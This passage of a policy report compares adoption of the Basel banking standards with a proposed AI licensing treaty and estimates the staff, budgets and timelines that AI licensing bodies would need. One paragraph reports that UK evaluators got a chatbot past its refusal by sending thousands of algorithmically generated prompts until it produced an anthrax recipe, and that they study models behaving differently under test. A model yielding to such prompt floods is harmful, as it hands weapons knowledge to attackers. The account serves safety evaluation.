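| Basel II, internal ratings | The bank | $739,000 at a 1 percent chance of default, $396,000 at 0.25 percent | Test the model and withdraw permission if it fails |

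Jones and Zeitz quote a Bank of England official who said supervisors need a "credible capacity to withdraw the permission" to use a risk model. Even members of the Basel Committee found this difficult. Basel II lowered the capital their largest banks had to hold, in some cases by nearly 30 percent.

After the 2008 financial crisis, Basel III required banks to hold more and better capital, along with enough liquid assets to survive 30 days of severe stress. It also set a minimum leverage ratio, under which capital must equal at least 3 percent of a bank's exposures whatever their risk weights, in case the models used to set those weights are wrong. Regulators can order an extra buffer of capital when lending grows dangerously fast, but to use it well they have to recognize a credit bubble before it bursts. Basel I was 30 pages long, Basel II more than 300 and Basel III more than 600.

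### How many countries adopted each part

Jones and Zeitz, both at the University of Oxford, measured how much of this rulebook countries outside the Committee had adopted. They used surveys by the Financial Stability Institute, part of the Bank for International Settlements, that covered 100 jurisdictions from 2004 to 2015. They divided the standards into eighteen components, ten from Basel II and eight from Basel III, and counted a component as adopted once the regulator had published a final rule.

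Adoption was widespread but partial. By 2015, 71 of 100 jurisdictions had adopted some part of Basel II, but the average was only 3.5 of its ten components. Forty-one had adopted some part of Basel III, with an average of 1.3 of its eight components. Regulators mostly chose the simpler parts. Only 19 jurisdictions let banks use their own models for any kind of risk, and that number had not grown since 2010.

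The surveys were voluntary, and nobody outside checked the answers. Regulators who had adopted more of the rules were perhaps more likely to reply, so true adoption may be lower than the surveys show. That makes the finding of shallow adoption more convincing.

*The Basel framework in 100 jurisdictions* (Hohl, Sison and colleagues, 2018) reports on a newer survey, from May 2018, and classes 60 jurisdictions as using Basel III, 10 as using Basel II and 30 as still using Basel I. A country counted as using Basel III if it had adopted the new definition of capital, the new minimum ratios and at least two of the Basel II methods for measuring risk, even if it had not adopted much of the rest.

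| Component | Adopters among 100 jurisdictions, 2015 | Adopters among 100 jurisdictions, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Basel III definition of capital | 34 | 60 |
| Liquid assets for 30 days of stress | 21 | 54 |
| Leverage ratio | 13 | 16 |
| Stable long-term funding | No data | 15 |
| Banks' own models for at least one kind of risk | 19 | 40 |

The increase is partly due to a change in who answered. The 2015 group included 22 countries in sub-Saharan Africa and 28 in Latin America and the Caribbean. The 2018 group had only 15 from all of Africa and 23 from the Americas, but 33 from Europe, 23 of which follow EU banking law. Of the 67 jurisdictions outside Europe, 29 used Basel III and 29 were still on Basel I.

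The poorest countries adopted the fewest Basel rules. The University of Oxford's *Basel standards and their widespread but selective adoption* looks at 45 low- and lower-middle-income countries in 2015 and counts how many of 22 components from Basel II, Basel III and an interim revision each had adopted. Nineteen had adopted none, 21 had adopted one to nine, and five had adopted ten to thirteen.

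### What predicted adoption

Jones and Zeitz then used linear regression to look for characteristics of countries that adopted more of the Basel rules. They counted the Basel II components each country had adopted by 2008 and the Basel III components it had adopted by 2015. Nearly every regression included the size of the financial sector, measured by the ratio of private-sector credit to GDP. They added most other factors one at a time because data on poorer countries were patchy and many of the factors were correlated.

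| Difference between two countries | Extra Basel II components | Extra Basel III components |
|---|---|---|
| Private credit higher by 39 percent of GDP | About 2 | 0.3 |
| At least one of its own banks operates abroad | 1.15 | 0.76 |
| World Bank rating of regulatory quality higher by 0.7 points (one standard deviation) | About 1 | No clear effect |
| More supervisors per bank | No clear effect | No clear effect |
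| Banks already hold more capital | No clear effect | No clear effect |

The last row suggests that the cost of raising capital did not deter countries. Regulators in many developing countries, including over a third of those in Africa, already required more capital than Basel did. The complexity of the rules was a likelier obstacle. In a Financial Stability Board survey that Jones and Zeitz cite, supervisors in emerging and developing countries named a shortage of skilled staff as the main constraint.

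The regression on supervisors per bank seems to contradict this, but the staffing data were poor. China reported 16,546 supervisors and New Zealand reported seven, which suggests that regulators understood the question differently. The finding is therefore weak evidence that staff numbers do not matter.

The other results are only suggestive. Each regression used between 28 and 98 countries, and the Basel II result for banks operating abroad is only weakly significant. Adding factors one at a time also can't show whether good regulation leads to adoption or whether richer countries have more of both. Jones and Zeitz present the regressions as a plausibility check on their explanations.

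### Why regulators adopted rules that fitted badly

Basel II and III fit many developing countries poorly. The standardized approach relies on credit ratings, but many countries have no national rating agency, and the global agencies rate only the largest companies. Basel III addresses risks from complex securities, while a bank in a poor country may be in more danger from a fall in the price of its main export. Regulators often adopted the standards even when they knew about these problems.

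VoxEU's *Basel standards and developing countries* (2018) summarizes eleven case studies from an Oxford project on why countries adopted the standards. Politicians in Ghana, Rwanda and Kenya supported the standards because they wanted foreign investors to see their countries as financial centres. Large Nigerian banks wanted the standards so that foreign regulators would let them expand abroad. Vietnam's regulators wanted a common language with the supervisors of foreign banks opening there.

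Regulators in emerging markets also felt pressure from their peers to adopt Basel II and III, and some called these rules the "gold standard" even though they saw flaws in them. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank assess countries against the Basel Core Principles, a simpler set of standards for bank supervision. According to a 2018 University of Oxford policy brief, IMF and World Bank assessors warned some countries against adopting Basel II or III too quickly and encouraged others to go ahead.

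Adoption could also help a country's banks get services from abroad. The World Bank and Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Proportionality in bank regulation and supervision* (2021) reports a 2020 survey of 90 jurisdictions. Some had adopted the full standards, or stricter ones, to help their banks keep correspondent banks, the foreign banks that handle payments for them. Others wanted to satisfy rating agencies or the supervisors of countries where their banks operated.

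Iran is an extreme example. Three days after economic sanctions were lifted in January 2016, its central bank governor promised to move quickly to the latest Basel standards to reassure foreign companies, which saw Iran's banks as a weakness (Jones 2020, *Regulatory interdependence in global finance*, a draft introduction to the Oxford project's book).

### Pakistan and Ethiopia

Pakistan adopted more of Basel II and III than most of the countries the Oxford project studied. In the 1990s and early 2000s its politicians wanted to promote financial services, and its regulators then pursued what they saw as best practice. As Pakistani banks expanded abroad over the following decade, they came to support Basel III too. VoxEU calls the result "substantive compliance", meaning that banks and supervisors followed the rules in practice. It attributes this to the international interests of Pakistan's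 politicians, regulators and banks.

**Ethiopia** was the only one of the eleven cases that had adopted no part of Basel II or III by January 2019. It had no multinational banks, and its own banks had little foreign business, so they gained nothing from adopting the standards. The government also wanted to direct credit to chosen industries, as several East Asian countries had done while industrializing, and Basel rules discourage this. *Room to Manoeuvre* (Jones, Beck and Knaack, 2018) reports that Ethiopia's supervisors saw little use for the newer standards in a simple banking system and concentrated on Basel I.

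Ethiopia's choice may have suited it better than adopting rules it could not apply. Its supervisors were short of staff and money, and a complex rulebook would have diverted some of both from basic inspections. The case studies explain why governments adopted the standards, but do not show whether the standards made Pakistan's banks safer.

### Adoption without enforcement

Supervisors do not always enforce published rules. Jones and Zeitz draw no conclusions about compliance, because earlier research showed that laws could match the Basel standards while banks and supervisors carried on as before. In Malaysia and Thailand, for example, powerful family-owned banks fought disclosure rules that would have revealed how much they lent to related companies.

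The member states of the West African Economic and Monetary Union share one banking supervisor, the Banking Commission. Research from 2009 found that it lacked the power to make banks correct their faults. By 2018 the Commission was planning an ambitious adoption of Basel II and III, with encouragement from the IMF, although its banks did little business abroad and had little enthusiasm for the rules. Its powers may have grown since 2009, but pooling supervision had not given it the power to enforce corrections, and more complex rules would not have done so either.

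In a 2018 survey by Hohl and colleagues, 40 jurisdictions let banks use their own models. Six of these had adopted the leverage ratio, and another 24, all in Europe, had a floor that limits how far models can reduce a bank's capital. The other ten had adopted the most difficult part of the rulebook without either of these simple safeguards, so a mistake in a bank's model could go straight into its capital requirement.

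### The remedies and what came of them

The Oxford project advised national regulators to adopt only the components that address their own banks' main risks, and to rewrite those for local conditions. Kenya's central bank did much of this. It adopted Basel II's standardized methods but not the option for banks to use their own models, and it wrote liquidity rules simpler than Basel III's. Indonesia, a member of the Basel Committee, wrote simplified rules for its small market in securities backed by loans. Reviewers from other members still judged it "largely compliant".

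This approach is called proportionality, which means matching each requirement to the risk involved and to the resources of the body that must carry it out. A regulator can apply simpler rules to every bank, or keep the full rules for large international banks and simplify them for the rest. Proportionate rules can also be stricter than the Basel standards. Of the 60 Basel III countries in the 2018 survey, 18 set higher minimum capital ratios than required.

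The Oxford researchers thought the Basel Committee should do more to simplify its standards for regulators with few staff. Such a regulator has to study hundreds of pages to find out which parts it can safely drop, then explain to politicians why its rules fall short of best practice. They therefore proposed that the Committee write simpler options into the standards from the start, say when countries should leave parts out, and give poorer countries a larger role in drafting.

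In 2011 the Financial Stability Board, the IMF and the World Bank advised countries with few international banks or too few skilled supervisors to put the Core Principles first. Regulators continued to adopt Basel II and III, partly because investors had no other widely recognized sign of good supervision. The Oxford project therefore called for other ways to show that a country supervises its banks well.

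The Center for Global Development's *Making Basel III Work for Emerging Markets and Developing Economies* (2019) came from a task force of economists and current and former central bankers. Thorsten Beck, one of its chairs, had also helped lead the Oxford project, so the two sets of advice are not independent. The task force also supported proportionality and suggested that regulators replace some models with a simple capital surcharge where data are scarce.

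But the task force warned that if every country adapted the rules differently, the common standard could disappear. It recommended that regulators in each region agree on one simplified set of rules within principles set by the international bodies. It also wanted the IMF and World Bank to treat compliance with the Core Principles as the main sign of good regulation and to assess countries regularly. Governments could then show investors that their supervisors were capable before adopting a complex rulebook. However, according to the University of Oxford, there is surprisingly little evidence that following the Core Principles makes banks more stable.

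International support for proportionality has grown since then. In November 2019 the Basel Committee and its consultative group, which includes regulators from outside the Committee, issued a joint statement that countries could apply the standards proportionately as long as this did not weaken banks. In the 2020 survey, more than 80 percent of the 90 jurisdictions were applying proportionate rules to at least part of their financial system. In 2022 the Committee published guidance on how to apply the standards proportionately.

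Fewer than a quarter of the regulators using these rules had assessed whether they work. About 45 percent said the rules had significantly or materially helped stability, and none reported harm, but these are regulators' judgments of their own policies. Some found that designing simpler rules took more staff time than expected. Low- and lower-middle-income jurisdictions made up only about a quarter of respondents, so the survey is a limited guide to the countries with the least capacity.

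The countries that write the standards have also been slow to apply them. About a third of the Committee's members had fully implemented the final Basel III rules by the end of September 2025, nearly three years after the starting date, according to Risk.net's *Basel III adoption gap widens as Turkey and India stall*. Neither India nor Turkey had any of the revised rules in full effect, although an official at India's central bank had warned in 2015 that any deviation from global standards would hurt the country's reputation.

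The official summary is more positive because it counts each part of the rules separately. The Basel Committee (2025) reported that the revised rules on credit and operational risk were in effect in around 80 percent of member jurisdictions. Members also differ in which banks they apply the standards to. The EU applies them to all its banks, while the United Kingdom plans a lighter regime for small domestic ones, according to Mondaq. A treaty on AI licensing should therefore not assume that the leading states will meet its deadlines, even if they wrote the criteria.

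### Missing raters and missing evaluators

A state without AI evaluators would be in a similar position to a bank regulator in a country without credit rating agencies. The regulator can still adopt the standardized approach, but unrated loans get much the same weights as under Basel I, so the country takes on a longer rulebook for little benefit. Likewise, a state could copy licensing criteria that require an independent evaluation but have nobody to carry one out.

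The criteria would need a rule for missing evaluations. Basel II gives an unrated company a lower risk weight than a company with a very poor rating, so a weak borrower can do better by staying unrated. If an AI treaty had the same flaw, a developer might avoid a test that its model was likely to fail. A safer rule would treat a missing evaluation as a failed one.

Missing AI evaluations are easier to get from abroad than missing credit ratings. To rate a Ghanaian company, an agency needs reliable accounts, auditors and credit records from Ghana. An AI model is the same file wherever it runs, so a state could rely on a British or Korean evaluation of its dangerous abilities and add its own tests in local languages. This depends on the other government sharing its results, whereas a rating agency normally sells its ratings to anyone.

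Banking regulators with few staff could also choose a simpler method. Basel I is crude, but it gives a usable risk weight for every loan. There is no equally simple method for determining whether a frontier model is safe. A computing threshold identifies which models need examination but does not measure how dangerous they are.

Simple limits would still be useful as a safeguard, as the leverage ratio is. A small state could refuse any model above a fixed threshold unless two recognized institutes had cleared it, whatever the developer's tests showed. The ten jurisdictions that allowed banks' models without a backstop are a warning against relying on a developer's tests alone.

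### Criteria adopted for show

Reputation would probably be an even stronger motive under an AI treaty. Adopting Basel III may help a country attract investors, but the reward is vague. If the treaty made certification a condition for buying advanced chips, as Trager and colleagues propose, a government that wanted data centres would have an immediate reason to pass the required laws, but much less reason to refuse a developer a licence afterwards.

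Pakistan's experience suggests that rules adopted for reputation are sometimes enforced. Its banks needed foreign regulators to trust their supervisor. An AI developer that sold its models in certified countries would have a similar interest in a credible home regulator, and might accept close examination to protect its sales. A company that only rented out computing power would have less reason to accept this, unless it also needed a steady supply of new chips.

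The treaty body could check whether a country applies the rules it has adopted by asking for a sample of the regulator's decisions, the evidence behind them and any conditions it had enforced. The Basel surveys record which rules countries say they have published. That information is easy to collect but would not reveal a regulator that approved everything.

### Where the harm would fall

The strongest argument for letting countries tailor banking rules is that each country mostly bears the consequences of its own choice. Jones explains that a banking crisis in a country at the edge of the financial system has a limited impact elsewhere, because such a country has ties to only a few others and holds a fairly small share of the assets of the countries at the centre. If Ethiopia simplifies its rules too far, Ethiopian depositors and taxpayers will pay most of the cost, so their government has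 a reason to be careful.

Banks that operate in several countries are an exception. The Basel Committee requires its members to apply the full standards to internationally active banks. The Center for Global Development's task force wanted extra rules for banks important to a whole region, such as those that have spread across Africa.

A dangerous frontier model would resemble one of the largest international banks more than a local lender, because copies can cross borders and a small host state might suffer little of the damage. Suppose a lighter rule saves the host $20 million but adds $100 million of expected harm worldwide. If 90 percent of that harm falls at home, the host loses $90 million to save $20 million and has good reason to keep the stricter rule. If only 5 percent falls at home, the host loses $5 million and has a reason to relax the rule, although the world is $80 million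 worse off.

By the Basel Committee's reasoning, the full criteria should apply to frontier models everywhere. Having 27 or 190 different versions would also be more dangerous than in banking, because developers could choose the weakest. Bank regulators' other argument for tailoring, that financial systems differ, also carries less weight, because a model's ability to help someone make a weapon does not depend on the host country's exports or financial markets.

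Lack of staff is still a good reason to give some states lighter duties, but the treaty can do this by changing who does the work or when the duty begins, for example by applying it only once a state hosts frontier development. Parties could also adapt the format of reports, the languages of the tests and the division of work between ministries without making a licence easier to get. A state that wanted stricter conditions could add them without making its neighbours less safe, as the 18 countries with higher capital ratios did.

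## How much staff, money and time a licensing authority needs

No government licenses frontier models yet, so nobody knows how much staff, money and time the job would take. The closest comparisons are the UK's AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the EU's AI Office, each of which does part of what a licensing authority would do.

### What the existing bodies have

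Britain's AI Security Institute is the largest. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports roughly 100 employees, drawn from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, and £360 million of government money. The institute itself counts more than 100 technical staff, plus policy and operations teams, so the newspaper's figure may be low. Neither source specifies how many years the money covers. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts the US centre's $10 million a year at about an eighth of the British budget, which implies Britain spends about $80 million a year. At that rate, £360 million (about $480 million) would last six years.

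Much of the institute's work is trying to get past models' safeguards. In May four of its experts asked a chatbot how to make anthrax. When it refused, they used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts until it produced a recipe. The same team got hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours. Other staff measure how well models carry out cyberattacks, or study whether models behave differently when they recognize a test. In April the institute published its findings on Anthropic's Mythos model six days after the company announced it.

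A licensing authority would have to do more than the institute, which has no regulatory power. The New York Times reports that developers do not tell the institute how they train their leading models. An authority with the same 100 people would also need lawyers, data-centre inspectors and officials to handle appeals.

The US centre is much smaller, and nobody seems to have published its headcount. Gates and Szakal (2026), who work for its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, give its current funding as $11.0 million in *NIST Budget Update*. The administration has asked Congress for $28.0 million for fiscal 2027 to test models for cyber, chemical and biological threats and to analyse Chinese models. In June a House committee advanced a bill that would write the centre into law and authorize its funding (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced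 by House Science*, 2026). Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Congress in January that the centre could "certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026).

The centre has problems besides money. The government hired a director in April and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of the parent agency has been filling in since. The centre has stopped publishing its test reports, and two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff now report informally to a White House office. The government recently renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. A licensing authority with that much turnover at the top would struggle to decide similar applications consistently.

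The EU's AI Office had 145 staff in six teams in July 2026, a Commission official told Soares (2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). According to Pisonero Hernández (*40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*), its regulation and compliance team had 34 people and its safety team had 38, most of whom have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The Office is the only one of the three that can order a developer to do anything, though it cannot issue licences.

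Outside estimates of the staff the EU AI Office needs to supervise AI models are two to three times what it has. Its compliance and safety teams had 72 people in July. A report by Pour Demain, a policy organization, recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, wanted at least 200 in the compliance and safety teams, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, subject to the 2027 budget, which would bring the two teams to 110 people if they received all of them.

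### Pay and the supply of evaluators

The British institute pays staff outside its senior leadership up to £145,000 a year (about $195,000), almost exactly the top of the ordinary US federal pay scale in Washington ($195,200). Many of its staff turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies for what some of them call a "tour of duty". The EU finds hiring harder. Its recruitment is slow largely because its fixed pay scales compete badly with private AI salaries, according to *EU blir världens AI-polis* on the Swedish business site Dagens PS. Transformer found that at least two members of the AI Office had moved to the British institute in 2025.

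A small state would recruit from the same pool of people. A dozen states hiring eight evaluators each would need 96 in total, nearly as many as the British institute employs. Training could increase the supply, but the first few states to need evaluators would mostly hire them from one another or from London.

Finance ministries are another obstacle, even in a fairly large country. Poland planned to give its AI regulator a separate bureau with its own legal personality, but the finance ministry objected to the cost, and the February 2026 draft law placed the supporting staff inside the digital ministry. The Blavatnik School of Government's *The AI Act's enforcement gap* points out that the digital ministry controls the regulator's staff, budget and infrastructure, although the regulator is supposed to oversee that ministry's policy area independently.

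### How long the UAE's nuclear regulator took

The United Arab Emirates had no nuclear industry when it decided in 2008 to build power reactors. It founded the Federal Authority for Nuclear Regulation (FANR) by law in September 2009, and FANR then had to judge an application from the state's own nuclear company.

| Step | Date | Months after founding |
|---|---|---|
| Company applies to build the first two reactors | December 2010 | 15 |
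| FANR licenses construction | July 2012 | 34 |
| Company applies to operate them | March 2015 | 66 |
| FANR licenses the first reactor to operate | February 2020 | 125 |

The ten and a half years to the first operating licence overstate how long it takes to build a regulator. Much of that time went on building the plant, and the licence came years later than planned, partly because the operating company was not ready. The 34 months to the construction licence are a better guide, and the review took 19 of those months.

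FANR was quick because it started with experienced staff. Its first director general, William Travers, had been a senior official at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and he recruited other foreign specialists while the authority trained Emiratis. The reactors were also copies of a South Korean design that Korea's regulator had already examined, and the International Atomic Energy Agency had published safety standards FANR could use. Even so, FANR reviewed about 14,000 pages, made more than 185 inspections and sent the company some 2,000 requests for further information before issuing the operating licence.

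An AI regulator with the UAE's money could copy the hiring policy of FANR, the country's nuclear regulator. The rest of FANR's approach would be harder to copy, because there are no settled standards for judging frontier models and each new model differs from the last. FANR's staff, by contrast, were still inspecting the same reactor design in 2020 that they had learned in 2011.

Britain's AI Safety Institute shows how quickly a government can build a testing team when it doesn't have to write a law first. The government announced the institute in November 2023 and published its first model test results in May 2024. But the institute could recruit from London's many AI researchers, including those at Google DeepMind.

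### What goes out of date first

GPT-2, an early language model that often became incoherent within a few paragraphs, came out in February 2019. All language model development since then has taken less time than FANR took to issue its first operating licence.

METR, the private testing organization, measures progress by a model's "time horizon", the length of task the model completes half the time, judged by how long a skilled person would need. Most of the tasks are in software. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. METR put Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, at about 12 hours. In the January table, the horizon doubled every 89 days from 2024 onwards and every 196 days over the whole series since 2019.

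In March METR corrected a modelling assumption, which lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20 percent. It also warns that its current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and it lists Claude Mythos Preview only as "at least" 16. Britain's institute estimated in May that METR's stricter measure, the length of task a model completes 80 percent of the time, was doubling about every four months, which is a safer figure for recent progress than 89 days. A model whose horizon on software tasks has doubled is not necessarily twice as dangerous.

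Suppose a state takes 30 months to pass a law and staff an authority. In that time, horizons would grow about 25-fold if they double every 196 days, or about 180-fold if they double every four months. Neither projection is reliable that far ahead, but under either one, the first models the authority examined would be very different from those its founders had in mind.

Tests would become outdated fastest. If the best models can complete tasks that take a person 12 hours, they would outgrow a test suite whose hardest tasks take a person 48 hours once that task length doubled twice. This would take eight months at the faster rate and thirteen at the slower. It happened even sooner with METR's latest suite, which was published in January 2026. By May, the best model had reached the limit of what the suite could measure.

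The evidence favours budgeting to rewrite tests of what a model can do every year. IFP, an American think tank that wants the US centre to have more money, expects instead that evaluations, once built, "can run for many years before needing major updates", so a government could spend heavily at the start and then move the engineers to other work. This may hold for some tests. Whether a model will explain how to make anthrax will still matter in ten years, although the tricks for getting an answer will change.

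If a law sets a computing threshold for licensing, regulators have to keep lowering it as algorithms improve. A criterion that describes a result, such as "the model must not help a novice make a nerve agent", can last much longer. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission change its threshold without new legislation. A small state could do the same by putting its threshold in a schedule that its regulator can amend.

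Nobody has measured how quickly evaluators' skills become outdated, but evaluators probably keep up if they test new models every month and fall behind if they have none to test. Staff turnover may matter more. If evaluators stay for two years on average, a team of eight has to recruit continually to replace the four who leave each year. Powers to enter a data centre or refuse a licence hardly go out of date, but they take the longest to obtain.

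### One site and one applicant

The following example compares what a national regulator, a share in a regional body and an outside examiner would cost one invented state. The state has a single large training site with 20,000 advanced chips, and one foreign developer wants to use it. All the results are illustrative, and they rest on these assumptions:

- The developer brings one new model a year, and each application takes eight specialists a full year, including later checks.
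- Every post costs $454,000 a year. IFP puts a technical post at about $350,000 with benefits and other employment costs, then adds 10 percent for overhead. On that total it adds another 10 percent for contractors and 8 percent for computing.
- Institutes abroad supply the tests free of charge.
- The national regulator has 20 posts: eight evaluators, four inspectors for the site and its security, four lawyers and licensing officers, and four managers and support staff.
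- The regional body has 26 posts, and its six members pay equal shares. The state also keeps four people at home.
- The outside examiner charges one and a half times what its staff cost. The state keeps six people at home, because it has to choose the examiner, manage the contract and inspect the site itself.
- The licensing law takes 18 months to pass. Hiring and training take another 12, and the contract with an examiner takes 3. The regional agreement takes 24 months, during which the national law also passes, and the body then needs 12 months to hire.
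- The developer pays no fees. In practice it could pay some or all of the cost under any of the arrangements.

The regional body would cost $11.8 million a year in total, of which the state pays a sixth.

| | National regulator | Share in a regional body | Outside examiner |
|---|---|---|---|
| People the state employs | 20 | 4 | 6 |
| Work it shares or buys each year | None | One sixth of 26 posts | Eight specialists for a year |
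| Yearly cost to the state | $9.1 million | $3.8 million | $8.2 million |
| Time until it can judge an application | 30 months | 36 months | 21 months |

The regional body is the cheapest and the slowest. The examiner is ready 15 months sooner but costs more than twice as much.

These sums are all small compared with the cost of the project. At the 2025 price of about $500,000 for sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, 20,000 chips would cost $625 million, and even the national regulator would cost about 1.5 percent of that each year. A state that hosts such a site could recover the money from the developer, but would find it harder to hire eight evaluators.

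On the Associated Press's figures, Britain spends around $800,000 per employee, partly because it also pays for outside research. At that rate, all three options would cost about three-quarters more, but their order would stay the same because the cost of every post would rise by the same proportion. The number of applications and the way the region shares its costs matter much more.

| What changes | National regulator | Share in a regional body | Outside examiner |
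|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $9.1 million | $3.8 million | $8.2 million |
| Two applications a year | $12.7 million | $3.8 million | $13.6 million |
| One application every four years | $9.1 million | $3.8 million | $4.1 million |
| The state pays half the regional budget | $9.1 million | $7.7 million | $8.2 million |
| Both of the last two | $9.1 million | $7.7 million | $4.1 million |

The last row is the only one in which the regional body is not the cheapest option, and it is a realistic case. The state has the region's only large site, so its neighbours would expect it to pay more than a sixth of the regional body's budget. If its developer also applied only once every four years, the examiner would cost about half as much as the state's regional share. With one application a year, the regional body stays cheapest until the state pays 54 percent of the budget, but that threshold falls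 to 19 percent, barely more than an equal share, with one application every four years.

The examiner costs less than the national regulator, but the gap is small enough that changing any of several assumptions could reverse it. The examiner would cost more than the national regulator if it charged more than 1.75 times its costs. Even at its original price, it would cost more if the state could hire lawyers, managers and support staff for a third of the American rate while paying evaluators and inspectors the full rate. The national regulator would then cost $6.7 million and the examiner about $7.0 million, counting two of the six people at home as technical.

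The assumption that tests will be free may be the least safe one. IFP estimates that the US centre would need $24.6 million a year to develop evaluations and standards properly, out of a full budget of $84 million. A limited version of the centre would cost $26 million in all. The $24.6 million covers more work than a small state needs, but a national regulator that had to pay for all of it would cost about $34 million a year. A state that joined a regional body instead would pay about $8 million as its share. An examiner that already had tests could spread their cost over all its clients, so it would still cost less than a national regulator even if it raised its prices considerably.

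The timings depend mostly on what the state has done before the developer arrives. If it passed its licensing law when it joined the treaty, an examiner could start within 3 months and a national regulator within 12. The regional body would still take 36 months, because its members have to negotiate the agreement. If a suitable regional body already existed and could admit the state in 3 months, that option would take as long as the examiner, 21 months without a law in place and 3 with one. The Pacific states took seven years to bring their aviation treaty into force, and a region that took as long would need about eight years before its AI body could judge an application.
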